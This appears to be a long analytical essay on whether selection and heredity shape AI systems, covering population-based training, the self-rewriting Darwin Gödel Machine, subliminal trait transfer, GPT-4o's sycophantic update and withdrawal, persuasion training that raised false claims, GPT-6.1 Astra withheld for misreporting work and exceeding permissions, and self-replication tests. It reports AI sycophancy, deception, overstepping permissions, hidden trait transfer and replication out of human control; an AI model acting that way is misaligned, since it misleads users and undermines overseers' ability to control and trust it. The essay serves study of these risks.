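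The researchers also tried a remedy they called context swapping, which moves the learners around among copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperation then no longer raises the cooperator's own rank, and in the simple tests it dropped to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. (With small populations and very short intervals it still reached as much as 20%.)

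The remedy did not work well in a more realistic setting, a simulated news service whose recommender could influence both what readers were interested in and which kinds of reader stayed. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner and readers' interests changed more. Within a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. The simulation had such changes built in, so the finding is only that the outer loop increased them, and only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Less accurate recommenders caused less change than their counterparts without an outer loop.

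The systems in this experiment were tiny, with one adjustable parameter for each prisoner's dilemma player and one layer in the recommender. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism exists but gives little evidence of how strong it would be in a large language model. Still, the difficulty of keeping a learner short-sighted also arises with modern agents. Redwood Research asks how much of its work an agent treats as one episode, meaning a set of actions that share a reward. An agent that cares only about a brief episode can't accomplish much within it, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode could gain far more by seizing control. Redwood Research suggests that developers might narrow an agent's concern further by rewarding each action separately, but notes that technical details of common training methods can also change these incentives by accident.

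### Breeding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies selection to working software agents. It started with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gave it instructions and two tools. Only this code evolved, while the language model's parameters stayed fixed.

In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Another language model reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement, and the parent edits its own code to implement it. The system then tests the resulting child on programming problems. It discards children that do not run or can no longer edit code, and keeps the others in the archive regardless of their scores. In the main experiment, it discarded almost half of the children.

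The choice of parent favours high scores but makes room for agents that have had few chances. If an agent solves a fraction $\alpha$ of the problems and already has $n$ working children, its weight in the draw is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%, if neither has children. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely.

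Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always breeds from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The experiment in the second row is the closest thing in AI research to the mutation-accumulation experiments on *E. coli*. Each agent studied its failures and tried to improve, but every working child replaced its parent regardless of its score. After 80 rounds the agents had gained three percentage points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. Deliberate design is one of the things that might make selection unnecessary, but here it achieved almost nothing without selection among the results. The gap between these agents and the full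 system is too wide to be explained by chance, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

The gain came from copying good agents more often while keeping the mediocre ones available, not from removing weak agents. The version that always bred from the best agent ended about ten points behind the full system on SWE-bench. The final winner's ancestors included two agents that had scored worse than their parents.

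The archive therefore makes the Darwin Gödel Machine an example of cumulative selection, with exact inheritance of code. It accumulated rules of thumb, with later agents making several attempts at a problem, comparing the results and taking account of earlier attempts. These rules could carry over to a different language model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5% of the problems, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. A similar transfer on Polyglot added only about one percentage point.

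The headline figures need some discounting. The Polyglot score of 38.0% came from a set of 50 problems that had also been used to help choose which agents became parents. On the full benchmark the best agent scored 30.7%, so part of the apparent gain was probably luck or a close fit to those 50 problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the version of SWE-bench used here "Flawed" in September 2026, after OpenAI had found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 hard problems it audited. Selection based on faulty tests can favor agents that fit the faults.

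Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour. They kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and the agents could not alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. But the researchers warned that if the benchmarks fail to measure safety, the loop could amplify bad behaviour over successive generations. One run cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks, which limits how many generations anyone is likely to produce this way.

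Later systems have moved in opposite directions. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent instead rewrites its own tools while it works on a problem, so the learning happens within one system and needs no population.

### Records of use as training data

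Retraining on records of use can spread a habit without discarding any model. Suppose a habit appears in 10% of an assistant's conversations, and the developer keeps 50% of the conversations that contain it and 40% of the rest. The habit then appears in about 12% of the records kept. If each new version reproduces its training records faithfully and the developer filters them the same way each time, the habit appears in about half of all conversations after ten rounds. The individuals under selection are the records. The influence of customers or raters on which records survive is a matter of commercial filtering.

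The result depends heavily on how much other material the developer mixes in. If half of the training data in each round is fresh text in which the habit appears 10% of the time, the habit's frequency levels off just under 13%. The thousand firms behaved the same way when only some newcomers copied survivors.

As in Krueger and colleagues' recommender, the outputs of a deployed system can change its users, whose changed behaviour then supplies the next round of data. Lenski's bacteria also altered their surroundings, but the researchers gave them fresh medium every morning, and a developer has no similar supply of fresh users.

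### What a successor inherits

New models inherit traits from earlier ones partly through distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Developers use distillation to pass on useful skills. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that it can also pass on traits that nobody could find in the data. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher tells the teacher that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except numbers. The student, which starts from the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats. The student may then name cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal, with answers such as "Purrfect!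 Cats, of course!" *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that other researchers have transferred misaligned behaviour in the same way.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. Their theoretical explanation was that training on a teacher's outputs pulls a student with the same starting point toward the teacher in every respect, not only on the task at hand. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested two unrelated model families, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. With a Qwen teacher fond of dogs, an OLMo student named dogs 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% before training. With a teacher fond of tigers, the rate at which the student named tigers fell from 11.3% to 6.2%.

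A shared base now seems less necessary for transfer, though it may still help. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied base language models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, and found transfer between teachers and students that did not share starting parameters, training text, size or architecture. It also found that transfer can be stronger from one model to another than in reverse.

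Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the size of the adapter that holds the student's new learning. It was weak when the adapter was very small or very large, and disappeared when training adjusted all the student's parameters. It also depended on context. In one test, a Qwen student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given no instructions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, by contrast, reports that the effect does not require adapters. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the original claims but found that the strength of the effect varied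 between traits and tasks, and that one model showed almost no effect.

Subliminal learning is a form of heredity, and selection plays no part in it. The preference for cats didn't improve the student's number lists in any way that a developer would reward. The student acquired it because of how the network stores what it learns. A developer who reads the training data won't find it, and one who filters the data for quality has no particular reason to remove it. If a teacher had a harmful habit that testing hadn't revealed, distillation could pass it to the next model too.

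Selection could build on such traits only if they lasted for many generations, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists whether they persist through repeated distillation as an open question. The review is mainly about model collapse, the degradation that can occur when models train repeatedly on other models' output. The mutation-accumulation lines of *E. coli* are a rough parallel, since errors also build up in them when nothing removes them. A hidden preference that lost half its strength each generation would have about 3% of its original strength after five, and could not accumulate unless something else kept favouring it.

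## What commercial filtering removes and what it keeps

Some AI models stay on sale for years while others disappear within days, and companies build new models partly to preserve what customers liked about the old ones. Companies make these decisions, but customers influence them through ratings, subscriptions and complaints. A trait passed between models by subliminal learning fades unless something continues to favour it, and customers might do so. The best-documented case of customer influence is GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024.

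### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers use the word "sycophancy" for the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version came to be released. An update combines many small changes, which OpenAI first tests separately. One of the changes in this one was an extra reward signal in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

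User ratings tend to favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, if an agreeable answer scores 0.3 higher than a frank one on user ratings and 0.1 lower on the primary signal, frank answers earn more reward only while ratings carry less than a quarter of the total weight. Above a quarter, each round of training pushes the model towards agreeable answers.

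The training signal was the first filter, and the decision to launch was the second. OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

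The second filter failed because it measured nearly the same thing as the first. If training teaches a model to win approval, a trial that measures approval will show an improvement. Only the expert testers, who applied a different standard, came close to catching the fault.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI removed the update because of how the model behaved, even though users in the trial had liked the update. It also changed the filter by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promising to block launches over problems such as deception, even when user trials look good.

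OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better standard, but it is still a form of approval. Some of the people who had used GPT-4o longest were very attached to it.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that so many paying customers asked for it back that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that only paying subscribers got it back, and that some people were attached to the model because of its people-pleasing style.

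Hendrycks imagined an AI that survives because switching it off would be inconvenient, and GPT-4o is the closest real example so far. Some people liked its manner, and their protests kept it in ChatGPT for another six months, though it had no plan to make them protest. OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026.

OpenAI (2026) said in its retirement notice that users had valued GPT-4o for creative work and for its conversational warmth, and that their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The newer models let people choose a friendly style and adjust how warm or enthusiastic the answers are. After these changes, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

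That percentage probably understates how many people would have chosen it. If only one user in twenty could select GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Even 0.1% is 100,000 of every 100 million users. But OpenAI no longer had much to lose by disappointing them, since it could offer them a newer model with a warm manner.

The warmth outlasted GPT-4o, the model that had made it popular. It's unclear how to record this in the Price equation. GPT-5.1 might count as a descendant of GPT-4o that inherited its warmth, or as a descendant of GPT-5 that OpenAI's designers made warmer after reading complaints. The second description fits OpenAI's account better, and under it the change is part of transmission. Selection among models still had some influence, because the designers were responding to what customers had chosen.

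OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers through its programming interface, so the model was not gone in the way a starved bacterium is. The April rollback and the August return were both possible because the company keeps old versions, much as Lenski's laboratory keeps frozen bacteria that it can thaw decades later. A company can undo a bad replacement, which nature can't, but it can also bring back a bad model because people miss it.

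### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. An experiment can isolate the effect of an audience's choices. El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete in three simulated settings. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods on Amazon, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

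Training worked as follows:

1. The model reads a product description, a candidate's biography or an article, and writes two competing messages.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different personal histories, read both messages, comment on them and choose one.
3. In the simpler method, called rejection fine-tuning, the researchers train the model on the majority's choice and discard the other message.
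4. In the second method, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

Each model trained on 1,024 items per setting and was tested on 1,024 others. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then searched the messages for false claims and other harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. An untrained model would win half its contests against itself, so a win rate above 50% is a gain. "False claims" means misrepresentation of the product in the sales setting and disinformation in the other two.

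| Setting | Model | Win rate against the untrained version | False claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

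False claims became more common in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% of messages for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts encouraging harmful behaviour rose from 1.60% to 1.86% for Qwen and from 0.98% to 1.37% for Llama.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is because it pairs some figures from different models or training methods. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing paired with it comes from Llama with text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The social media figures, a 7.5-point gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, both come from the same model and method.

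Several of the increases are also too small to mean much. In the sales setting, Qwen's rise from 0.91% to 1.27% is only from about 9 messages in 1,024 to 13, which could easily be chance. Llama's rise, from about 23 to 27, is similarly small. Qwen's rise in the social media setting, from 17 messages to 49, is much too large to be explained by chance.

Qwen's rate of false claims also rose by more than choosing winners alone could produce. The audience kept one message of every two. If 1.66% of messages contained false claims, and such a message always beat an honest one, about 3.3% of the winners would contain false claims. A model that copied the winners exactly would reach 3.3%, but Qwen reached 4.79%. Unless the training articles led to more invention than the test articles, the rest of the rise came from how the model generalised from its training.

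El and Zou's examples suggest how this happens. In a post about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta, the untrained model gave no casualty figures. After rejection fine-tuning it correctly reported at least 78 dead, and after text feedback it reported 80, a number that was not in the article. In a pitch for a watch case, the untrained model made no claim about the material. It mentioned "high-quality materials" after rejection fine-tuning and made up a silicone case after text feedback. Audiences apparently like detail, and a model that learns to supply detail will sometimes make it up. False claims could spread this way even if audiences did not prefer falsehood.

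### How much an audience notices

Real people also preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback, choosing them over the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. This is good evidence that the simulated training produces pitches that sell, but it doesn't show that people would keep buying after receiving a case made of a different material than the pitch claimed.

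The simulated customers saw only the two pitches and could not check them, so the model faced no penalty for false claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognize and punish such claims. Either an honest agent or one that cuts corners can gain market share, depending on how often clients discover the corner-cutting, which could not happen in this experiment.

El and Zou got different results when they repeated the experiment with a second audience of simulated people, described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of personal history. The trained models won by similar or larger margins on average. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. The pressure to win was at least as strong, so the differences must come from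 what each audience liked. Competition does not have a fixed effect on honesty, just as selecting hens for egg-laying does not have a fixed effect on how often they peck one another.

Providers can also limit what customers select for. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it did not allow such training on election content. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

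### The release that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI removed a model before any customer could choose it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking back.

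Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the model had also become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. An agent's habit of retrying when blocked is useful to customers unless the obstacle is a limit that somebody set on purpose.

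The two faults, exceeding permissions and misreporting work, make each other harder to filter out. Suppose an old version of a model completes 80% of tasks and exceeds its permissions in 1% of them, while a new version completes 85% and exceeds them in 3%. Per hundred tasks, the new version completes five more and commits two more violations, so it is worth selling only if a violation does less harm than two and a half completed tasks do good. But if the model hides what it did and clients notice one violation in five, the new version looks better to them until a violation does as much harm as twelve and a half completed tasks do good. Misreporting therefore makes a model's other faults look less serious to buyers who rely on its reports.

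OpenAI's tests caught this before release, and the company gave up a planned launch, presumably at some commercial cost. The decision is strong evidence that competition leaves developers some choice. It also shows how much release decisions depend on tests. In April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and a sycophantic model reached the public. By September 2026 it was testing whether its agents stayed within their permissions, and it did not release the model that exceeded them.

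However, the lineage continued. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression while continuing to refine the underlying model, which might contribute to later versions of GPT-6. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable systems and had only recently resumed, after cutting off their internet access.

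It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra descends from the model that OpenAI held back. If it does, the September decision worked more like correction than removal, and later training either eliminated the deception or only hid it from the tests. If OpenAI returned to GPT-6 Astra and started again, the decision ended a short branch. Either way, OpenAI produced the replacement with many of the same staff, tools and data, so the decision removed less than it appears, as when a farmer rejects a sow but breeds again from her parents.

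### How quickly models replace one another

OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for 21 months, apart from a brief absence in August 2025. It added GPT-5 that month and retired it in February 2026, after about six months. It then retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI removed all three to make room for its own newer models.

Releases came even faster in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in early September and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. According to its list of releases, GPT-6.1 Sol followed on 29 September, the day after the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. With GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI had released seven models in eleven weeks, including three versions of Sol in eight weeks.

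Most of this rapid turnover happened within one company. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, no rival lineage gained or lost a place, much as in Harris's single line of programs, which has no competitors. The number of retired models is therefore a poor measure of how intense selection is. A better measure would be how often customers' choices or a company's tests led one design to spread at the expense of another.

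New models within a family also tend to change together. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained both with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra. If such a method produces a bad behaviour, all the models may have it, and customers who switch between them will not select against it.

### Two million models and their relatives

Far more models exist outside the leading companies. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Other people had adapted many of these from earlier models, and the study used the recorded links between them to draw family trees. In one tree, a model from IBM's Granite series had 18 children. Thirteen were quantised copies, which store the parameters less precisely to run on cheaper hardware, and five were fine-tuned,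 meaning developers had trained them further. Only two of the 18 had children, but the whole tree had 147 models in five generations.

Laufer and colleagues treated each model's public description as its DNA. The description lists details such as the model's licence, languages and task, and many models also have a longer document called a model card. Models in the same family resembled each other far more than models picked at random, so this population has something like heredity.

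When Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions of fine-tuned models, siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, which is the usual one in biology. Suppose such errors gave 15% of children a different licence from their parent, which is the rate the researchers found. A child would then match its parent 85% of the time, but two siblings would match only about 72% of the time, because both would have to keep the parent's licence or, rarely, change to the same new one. The greater similarity between siblings means that different developers who adapted the same model had, on average, changed it in similar ways.

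The changes went in consistent directions:

- Licences moved from restrictive and commercial terms towards permissive ones. A single ordering of the 20 commonest licences accounted for 84% of all the changes.
- Models that handled many languages gave rise to models that handled fewer, usually English.
- Model cards roughly halved in length from parent to child, and about 30% of derived models had cards that contained phrases such as "automatically generated".
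- The listed task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed one ordering, broadly from general-purpose tasks to more specialised ones.

Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to pressures from the environment, such as demand for English-language products or developers' preference for openness. A difference between a parent model and its child belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, even though the word "pressure" suggests selection. There would be selection for English if English-only models had more offspring than multilingual ones, but the share of English models would also rise without selection if developers made English-only versions of multilingual models. The study measures changes between parent and child, and its data set could help to measure selection.

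The licences also show that people may not copy a rule even when it requires them to. Google's Gemma licence tells people who share a derived model to pass on the licence agreement. When developers changed that licence on a derived model, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such requirement. These developers ignored Gemma's requirement, apparently with few consequences.

These family trees are also shallow. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child. Since each model in these trees has one parent, only about 21% of the fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent. Some lineages last nearly 40 generations, but most stop after one, which leaves little opportunity for cumulative selection.

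All this evidence is limited because it covers public descriptions of models, not their behaviour. A developer can change a licence in seconds without changing the model's parameters, and a model can acquire a dangerous habit while its description stays the same. Many related models also have no recorded link to each other. The study gives the best available picture of who copies whom, and Rana and Singh's lineage records would extend that picture to agents. But the study doesn't measure whether habits such as deception or hoarding resources are spreading.

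### Too few lineages for selection to work well

The most capable models come from a handful of companies, each with its own lineage. Selection among so few is unreliable, for a reason that population geneticists worked out for small groups of animals. Suppose one lineage among $N$ has a trait that gives it a relative advantage $s$ in each generation. The chance that its type eventually takes over is roughly

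$$P = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

A trait with a 3% advantage that starts in one of a thousand lineages has about a 5.8% chance of spreading to all of them, compared with 0.1% for a trait that makes no difference. With five lineages, the chances are about 22% and 20%. The formula is only rough for such small numbers, but it shows that a modest advantage matters a great deal in a large population and hardly at all in a tiny one. Among five companies, the outcome depends mainly on luck unless some advantage is very large.

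Because there are so few lineages, it is also hard for anyone, including the companies, to tell which traits caused success. Suppose five companies' models differ in twenty habits that have no effect on sales, and each habit is present in two of the five. If two companies prosper, each habit has a one in ten chance of belonging to exactly those two, so on average two of the twenty habits will match the winners. A rival that copies whatever the winners have in common would copy those useless habits too, as Alchian's managers might copy a lucky firm's markup.

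A harmful habit can spread in the same way. If the company with the best distribution deals or the most loyal customers happens to have a model that hides its mistakes, more people will use a model with that habit. The selection term for the habit in the Price equation would be positive, even though the habit caused none of the company's success. Chance is therefore not a reassuring substitute for selection, and it makes any particular outcome hard to predict.

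Design has much more influence than selection when there are few lineages. Picking the best of five models supplies at most 2.3 bits of information, by the method Yudkowsky applied to companies, while the people who train a model choose its data, rewards, tests and instructions. Each company can also choose among many candidate versions before a release. This is a larger source of selection than competition between companies, but the company sets the standard for it. The millions of models on Hugging Face add few independent lineages, because most of them derive from a small set of base models. A successful adaptation changes the next base model only if the company building that model chooses to learn from the adaptation.

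### The owner's revenue and the model's survival

Commercial filtering mainly favors models that bring revenue to the company that owns them, and the company values a model's survival only as a means to that revenue. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o because most of its users had moved to another OpenAI product, although some people still wanted it. Cheaper models can also displace good ones. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*, a Japanese news report, says that GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for both input and output. It also says that the newer model beat the older one on a test of professional work at under a third of the cost per task.

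A model can still stay in service longer if users are attached to it. Suppose 30,000 subscribers paying $20 a month use an old model. If a fifth of them would cancel when it disappeared, withdrawing it would lose the company $120,000 a month, so the company will keep it only while running it costs less than that. If half would cancel, the figure rises to $300,000. Commercial filtering therefore favours attachment, within the limit set by running costs. The company can also avoid the loss by giving the next model the same endearing manner.

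The difference between what helps an AI persist and what earns revenue is greater when the AI resists its owner. A model that pleased no one but made itself hard to replace would raise the company's costs, giving the company a reason to get rid of it and avoid building another like it. Boudry and Friederich have a strong case here, because commercial filtering as it now works does little to favor traits that would let an AI system persist against its owner's wishes. It does more to favor traits that please customers or help finish their work, including flattery, invented detail and a tendency to push past limits when nobody is likely to notice.

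The resources that a successful model earns also go to the company. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg, and it can spend the proceeds on the next model in the same lineage, a different design or something else. A retail chain that makes money from its habits can open more branches that follow them, whereas GPT-4o's habits made money for OpenAI, which retired the model.

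## Whether self-replication would supply the missing selection

An AI system that copied itself and paid for its own computing would have no owner to collect its earnings or retire it, so the behaviors that helped it spread would become common. Boudry, Hendrycks, and Müller and colleagues all think such feral AI would be dangerous if it competed over many generations, but a program can copy itself for years without evolving.

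### Why copying is not enough

Selection cannot act among exact copies of one program, so the millionth copy is no better at surviving than the first. Computers copy files almost perfectly and can check the result, so copying errors would add few differences for selection to act on.

AI agents can still come to differ after copying, because many keep notes, memories and instructions that change as they work. Later generations inherit a useful discovery if the agent copies its current notes, but not if it makes every copy from the original files, because each generation then begins in the same state.

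Copying also removes no programs until computing runs short. Suppose one type of program doubles every day and another every two days, and each starts with a single copy. After twenty days there will be about a million copies of the first and about a thousand of the second. The faster type makes up almost the whole population, but the slower one has also grown.

For AI systems, that would happen soon. In the newsletter *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quotes an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that implies a rent of about $1.90 an hour for an H100, a chip that companies use to run AI models. If a program needed one such chip and doubled every day, the rent for all its copies would be about $2 billion an hour after thirty days. Patel also expects the rent to rise as AI improves, because a chip that could run a human-level software engineer would be worth far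 more to renters. Feral copies would then have to outbid companies that were using similar models to serve paying customers.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay by a biologist, recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* answers that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it. That answer can be broken down into four conditions:

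1. Running copies: a copy has to start up on another machine and be able to copy itself again.
2. Paid-for computing: the copies have to earn, or otherwise obtain, enough to keep running.
3. Heritable variation: copies have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit.
4. Unequal survival: the inherited differences have to affect how long a copy lasts or how many copies it makes.

A population of AI systems can sustain itself with running copies and computing power, but it evolves only if it also has heritable variation and unequal survival.

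### What tests of AI agents have found

Most of the evidence concerns running copies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations that divides replication across the internet into four abilities: obtaining the model's parameters, obtaining money or computing power, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running out of human control. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment, with simulated versions of many outside services. It tests the abilities separately and does not claim that an agent that passes every test could replicate, only that an agent that fails some of them probably could not.

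When AISI introduced the benchmark in 2025, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on the hardest versions of 9 kinds. A task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts would score above 50%. The models were good at handling well-defined websites and payments. They failed completely at the identity checks that give access to the ordinary financial system, and they struggled to set up copies that would last.

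AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks results over time on 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at starting copies and keeping them running. AISI judged that models were still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where an agent must complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in reality or that it would try to.

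If an agent gets through each of four stages 60% of the time, it completes the whole sequence in about 13% of attempts. With five attempts before somebody shuts it down, it leaves 0.65 new copies on average and the population dies out. With ten attempts, it leaves 1.3 and the population grows. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number. Better monitoring can push it below 1 without making the agent less capable.

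Newer evidence came in August 2026, when Clark reported that researchers from the University of Toronto and other institutions had built a prototype worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer. The worm ran an open-weight language model on the machines it took over and completed about 37% of its attacks. The researchers had supplied tools for the copying step, so the figure overstates the model's own ability. But the worm suggests that a population might not need to earn money, because it can run on computers that other people pay for.

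This self-replication still doesn't amount to evolution. Different copies tried different approaches to the same obstacle because a language model's output is partly random, much as a manager's prices would vary if she set them each year by tossing a coin. Clark describes no lasting change that one copy passed to the next.

Earning money honestly to pay for computing looks harder. At $1.90 an hour, one H100 costs about $46 a day, slightly more than the $41 a day that GPT-6 Astra made in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, and the most capable models need far more than one chip. An agent in a more profitable business might cover its costs, but none of the AI shopkeepers earned nearly enough to run an independent copy.

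Researchers have also studied whether agents copy themselves without being told to. By late 2025 AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Müller and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that AI systems had already done so "without explicit prompting", citing a 2025 experiment. These statements may not conflict, because an agent can copy itself as a step towards an assigned task that never mentions copying. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports tests of more than 20 agents in such situations, with realistic tasks and working conditions. The researchers measured how often and how severely agents replicated out of control, not only whether they could replicate, and found the problem to be common.

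*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that larger models were riskier than smaller ones in the same family, but that families behaved differently, so capability alone did not determine the risk. The first members of any feral population would therefore have habits that depended partly on which developer had trained them.

### Programs that did evolve

Tierra, Tom Ray's virtual world of self-copying programs, shows what happens when copying, inheritance and scarcity occur together. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that Ray wrote the first program himself and let the copies mutate. That program had 80 instructions. Whenever memory filled up, a built-in routine that Ray called the reaper deleted programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue for deletion.

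The best-known of Tierra's unplanned parasites had only 45 instructions, about 56% as many as its host, because it ran a neighbour's copying code instead of carrying its own. With less to copy, it could reproduce faster. It could not take over completely, because it could not copy itself without hosts. Its advantage therefore shrank as it became more common, which is one reason hosts and parasites could persist together.

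Ray started Tierra with a replicator. For *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google and the University of Chicago filled a computer's memory with short random programs, none of which could replicate. In the main version of the experiment, the computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result and separated them again. Either program could overwrite part of the other while the joined program ran. After enough of these encounters, a program tended to appear that wrote a copy of itself over its partner.

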